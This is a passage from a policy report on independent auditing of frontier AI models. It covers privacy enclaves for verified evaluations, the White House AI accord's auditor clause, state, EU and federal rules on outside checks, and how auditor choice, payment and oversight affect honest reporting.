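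Auditors face legal risks too. Brundage and colleagues warn that a developer might sue over an honest report that damaged its sales or share price. Auditors usually have much less money than developers, so they could reasonably turn down the riskiest systems, which most need checking. Brundage and colleagues suggest legally protecting auditors who follow good practice. They are warier of protecting developers, since broad protection from lawsuits in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

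#### Control over the story

Developers can usually influence when an outside assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessor may publish. They would lose much of that control if an enclave published every score automatically, though nobody published a score in the Gemini pilot.

Even a developer with a good result has reason to hesitate before having it verified. Dranove and Jin describe research on sellers who don't disclose their quality because they fear having to disclose again when it is lower. A developer's next model will probably be more capable, so it may well look more dangerous on the same test. Customers who had seen a verified result for the last model would notice if the new one had none.

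Disclosure can also hurt a whole industry. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, who were all reluctant to disclose long-term harms even if some brands were less harmful. The maker of the least harmful cigarette might have gained customers from its rivals but lost more because people gave up smoking. Frontier developers could have a similar reason to refuse a verified comparison if it would show that even the safest model was dangerous.

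### Reusing privacy enclaves for audits

Private inference could lower several of these costs. Once a developer has bought protected chips and adapted its software for customers, an audit needs only a small share of those machines. Substantial work remains, though, because customers and auditors want different things.

| What private inference gives a customer | What an auditor would still need |
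|---|---|
| Proof that approved software is running | A hash of the weights and settings that matches the developer's published commitment |
| Private prompts and replies | Permission to run test code, read activations or fine-tune the model, with limits on what leaves the enclave |
| The product as sold | Versions with the safety filters on and off |
| Protection that relies on the developer or its cloud company to guard the machines | Independent control of the hardware, or at least independent checks on who holds it |
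| A private answer | A signed result that the developer can't suppress |

Misuse monitoring creates a further problem. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's automated system can examine related requests without showing staff their content, but OpenAI still receives the category and severity of any alert. An auditor who asked hundreds of questions about dangerous pathogens would look very much like a criminal, so the alerts could reveal the test and its subject.

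OpenAI could exempt the auditor's account, but it would then know which account belonged to the auditor and could treat it differently. It might be better for the enclave to recognise a pass signed by the auditor and cancel the alert before anything reached OpenAI. Anyone who stole a pass could then misuse the model undetected, so OpenAI would want passes to expire quickly and work only on an isolated test machine.

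An enclave that is good enough for a bank's records could still be too weak for a secret test of dangerous capabilities, because the developer has a stake in the test result.

### Which incentives have changed behaviour?

Demand for privacy has clearly led developers to act. Cohere and OpenAI have built products to meet it, and Anthropic changed a policy on its most capable models. Security has also motivated developers, most visibly in Anthropic's work on checking its own models' outputs. In both cases, the developer or a paying customer gets most of the benefit.

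Interest in assurance about rivals has led to a public request and some early pilots, but the pilots run on test equipment, not on a frontier developer's main clusters. Verification might also bring developers lower insurance premiums, cheaper capital and better protection in court, but these benefits are still mostly hypothetical.

On the other hand, the pilot's confidential report and uninspected code show that developers protect their results and software even when they cooperate. The short periods evaluators get, such as SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5, show the pressure of release dates. Fear of legal liability is harder to observe, because a developer that avoids an audit for that reason is unlikely to say so.

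In the worked example, private inference is reducing c, but it doesn't raise the price customers pay for safety. Large buyers could raise that price by refusing to buy models without verified results. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments start with their own purchases for health and defence, though they acknowledge that some frontier developers don't sell to governments.

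## Do laws and agreements require this kind of access?

In autumn 2026 six American AI companies promised to hire outside auditors, and several governments have passed or proposed rules on outside checks. Most of these rules specify whether an outsider must examine a company's work, but not how much the outsider gets to see.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document with four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and set up an independent board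 committee to oversee all three.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's requirement that each company "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", whose "independent assessments" are to establish whether its controls, monitoring and detection work. The accord uses "independent" here without defining it, and none of its four layers sets terms for access. A company could therefore satisfy the clause by giving an auditor either three weeks of API access or a year inside the company.

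The clause also covers a company's controls rather than its models, so an auditor could confirm that biosecurity monitoring runs as designed without testing whether the model can help someone make a pathogen.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps it lists, or had promised to. The accord says it may "make sense to codify these steps" later. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the reporters that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

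The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the dates they agreed:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
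| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

The auditor may start a month before there is a minimum standard to audit against, which is awkward. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. If a company hires its auditor at the end of December, the board committee will meet about a month later, leaving barely enough time for the most limited kind of company audit.

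Under the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies are to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". So each company chooses its own auditor and presumably pays for the audit.

Anthropic has given more detail than the accord requires. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working as evaluators. Anthropic's reason is a form of the access dilemma. It can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it shows the material to outsiders who report their conclusions. This arrangement could give METR access to staff and records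 that no enclave contains. But the public has to trust METR's people, rather than the hardware or mathematics behind a signed test result.

### What the laws require

The table covers the main laws and proposals. None of those with clear terms requires a technical proof, although a regulator or auditor could usually treat one as evidence.

| Rule | Must an outsider check? | What access? | Technical proof |
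|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | No, but the developer must disclose how far outsiders took part | None guaranteed to auditors | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Yes, every year | Rules cover access to audit results, their retention and their publication | No requirement reported |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (enacted) | No, they regulate the auditors | Left to future standards | Future standards could accept it |
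| Virginia HB 797 (enacted) | No, it orders a study of licensing | None | Not addressed |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Not routinely, but the European Commission may evaluate a model | An API or other technical means, including source code, on request | Not required |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Usually, for models with systemic risk | Internals where appropriate, and a version with few safeguards | Not required |
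| Bills in the US Congress | Yes, through government evaluations | Evaluators inside companies, under one bill | Would depend on the new regulator |

#### The American states

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. The state trusts developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies get powers to verify the companies' claims. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that includes the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A developer can comply by reporting that it used no outside evaluators.

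SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A signed test record therefore has some legal use, though the law doesn't require one. An official who suspected a false score could compare it with the record instead of reconstructing the test from the company's files. Ziosi and colleagues think California still needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment, and note that New York and Illinois have built similar frameworks.

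Illinois went further on auditing. Its law requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised on this one. Annual audits are still infrequent for a product that changes every few weeks.

California's two newer laws concern auditors. AB 1405 creates a state register and bars anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for independent verifiers. These groups may be the best opportunity to bring verifiable computation into American law, because they could specify which attestations or proofs a registered auditor may rely on. The research by NIST and OpenMined could inform that work. Virginia legislators may consider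 a licensing bill in early 2027.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, but lets them do it themselves. Article 92 is stronger because it allows the European Commission to evaluate a model when the developer's documents are insufficient or when it is investigating systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this and request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer that refuses can be fined. However, this is a power to investigate, and most models could reach the market without the Commission using it.

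The code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter commits signatories to independent external evaluation unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it means that some models may not be evaluated externally.

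The code is unusually specific about access. Evaluation teams should get activations, gradients and token probabilities where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and at least 20 working days for most risks. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 would fall well short of that minimum. Signatories also promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an external evaluator's test runs without permission. A double-blind test in an enclave would enforce this promise, so European regulators could encourage such tests just by asking developers how they keep it, without a new legal principle.

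#### Washington

The federal government's scheme is voluntary too. The Federation of American Scientists explains that, under a June 2026 executive order, agencies use classified benchmarks to measure models' cyber capabilities. They ask participating developers to give them access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before the first release to selected "trusted partners". Although the benchmarks are classified, a developer could see the questions if the government ran them on that developer's servers.

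Congress has been working on more binding rules since at least the summer, when Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three later proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

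- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, an earlier form of which OpenAI backed in September, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

Government evaluators stationed at an AI developer would avoid much of the dispute over access, and they would not work for the developer. They would still need a way to check which model the developer later served.

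### Who picks and pays the auditor?

An enclave can prove that a stated test ran on a stated model, but it doesn't show why the auditor chose that test. A developer that picks its own auditor can pick one that sets easy tests and still get results signed by the hardware.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Large polluters there had to have their emissions audited each year, and they chose and paid their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half carried on as before. For the others, the researchers and the state regulator changed several things at once:

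- Random assignment: the plant no longer chose its auditor.
- Central payment: auditors got a fixed fee from a common pool instead of a fee from the plant.
- Repeat checks: independent technical staff went back and measured a random sample of the readings again.
- Pay for accuracy: in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat checks.

The old system was largely corrupt. Its auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just under the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the cut came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely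 to punish.

Honest reports changed behaviour in Gujarat because a regulator read them and could punish a plant, but under the White House accord the reports go to a committee of the company's own board.

#### What cryptography could replace

A rough calculation, with invented figures, suggests why the remedies work together. Suppose an audit pays $500,000, and an auditor who writes a damning report can expect to lose two future audits from that client, worth $1 million. If someone repeats one audit in five and always catches a false report, then lying pays unless the penalty exceeds $5 million, since

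20% × $5 million = $1 million

Few auditing firms of this kind could pay that. But if the next audit is assigned at random, a damning report costs the auditor nothing, and even a small penalty makes honesty the better choice.

Verifiable computation raises the chance of catching a falsified score from 20% to nearly 100%, provided the enclave signs the score and the relying party checks the signature. A penalty of just over $1 million is then enough to deter falsification. For reported scores, cryptography could therefore replace most of what the repeat checks did in Gujarat, at lower cost, because nobody has to rerun the test.

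An auditor who wants to please a client can do so without falsifying a score, by asking easier questions, setting a smaller token budget or reading an ambiguous answer generously. A signature doesn't make these choices easier to catch unless someone competent reads the questions. A second auditor who reran the same weak test would get the same weak result, so a useful repeat check would have to use new questions and possibly different methods. Signed records would help here too, because the second auditor could be sure of starting from the same weights and settings.

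Cryptography could also help run a random draw to choose the auditor. Suppose there are seven approved auditors. The developer and the regulator each commit to a secret number, then both reveal them. If the numbers are 41 and 88, the total is 129, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, so the third auditor on the list is chosen. Neither side can control the result as long as the other chose its number at random. But somebody still has to decide who is on the list and make the developer accept the draw, which requires a law or a contract.

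Cryptography cannot provide central payment, because someone has to collect the money. If the accord's six companies each put $1 million a year into a pool, it would cover ten of the most limited company audits at $600,000 each. Firms of that size could easily afford this, but the pool would cover little of the cost of the multi-year audits that could catch deliberate concealment.

Paying auditors for accuracy falls somewhere in between. It worked in Gujarat because the dust from a chimney can be measured, so the auditor's figure could be checked against the true one. A test score can be checked in the same way, but a judgement that a model's safeguards are adequate cannot, at least until something goes wrong.

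The comparison with Gujarat has limits. The experiment tested its remedies mostly as a package, so it doesn't show how much each contributed, and an AI regulator that adopted only one might get much less than an 80% improvement. Far fewer people can also examine a frontier model than can measure smoke. Choosing an auditor at random from three organisations would do little to ensure independence, particularly if their staff know each other and the developer's.

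### How independent are the evaluators?

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, has already raised this worry about METR. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges answers no, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and holds no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The evidence for closeness comes partly from METR, which disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

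When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the policy in September, he compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. The comparison is weak on the point SE Gyges raises, because a bank can't remove its supervisors. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) also questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

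Anthropic has set some conditions of its own, including that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. That rules out the most direct conflict of interest, but evaluators could still be swayed by friendship, shared offices or the hope of being invited back. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members have long warned about AI risk. These critics may suspect evaluators of exaggerating the danger, whereas others expect them to be too soft on developers.

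Verifiable computation could help a distrusted evaluator produce results that its critics would have to accept. If an enclave signs a score, the score is no less true because the evaluator has friends at the company or strong opinions about AI. But the signature would not show that the evaluator chose the right tests or drew the right conclusions, and critics mostly object to those choices and conclusions.

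The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, for the government's classified assessments. The centres' agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. They already have secure buildings and experience with the agencies concerned. They do depend on the government, but this is less of a problem when they are checking whether a company is hiding a dangerous model than when the government wants the model for itself.

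### Who audits the auditors?

The most direct criticism of the accord's audit clause comes from Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments. In her Fortune article, *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), she complains that the accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Strict accreditation rules would presumably bring Schellman business, but the clause's wording confirms her criticism.

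Desai describes an assessor that agrees to a narrow scope, perhaps after helping to design the controls under review, and then issues a favourable report that readers take as approval of the whole system. Desai proposes minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and independent review of the assessors' own work. Reports would also have to state what the assessor left out. An enclave could confirm some of the facts in such a report, but not that the scope was wide enough.

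Desai warns that expensive assurance could shut out small developers, but accreditation could also shut out small evaluators. Desai thinks assurance needs both technical researchers' knowledge of how models misbehave and professional assessors' skill in examining controls and evidence. A register that favoured professional assessors would exclude many of the people who have found the most serious faults in models. Krywko reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so accreditation rules would also go out of date quickly.

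Finance offers a model for supervising the auditors. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. The firms it regulates fund it, but a government commission oversees it. Without similar government oversight, AI developers would in effect be jointly hiring their own examiner. That might still be better than each hiring one separately, since no single company could dismiss the examiner.

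The other model followed the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the company's accounts despite having a reputation worth billions of dollars to protect. The Transparency Coalition cites Andersen as proof that a single fraud can destroy an auditing firm, but Congress concluded that the threat to an auditor's reputation wasn't enough. In 2002 it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Those companies still pay their own auditors, so the reform resembles the repeat checks in Gujarat without the central payment.

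An inspector of AI auditors would face the access dilemma again, because rechecking an audit requires renewed access to the model. Verifiable computation could allow this recheck, which is hard to do any other way. The developer could keep the audited weights in encrypted storage. A year later, the inspector could load them into an enclave, confirm that their hash matched the one in the audit report, and test the model with questions that the first auditor never asked.
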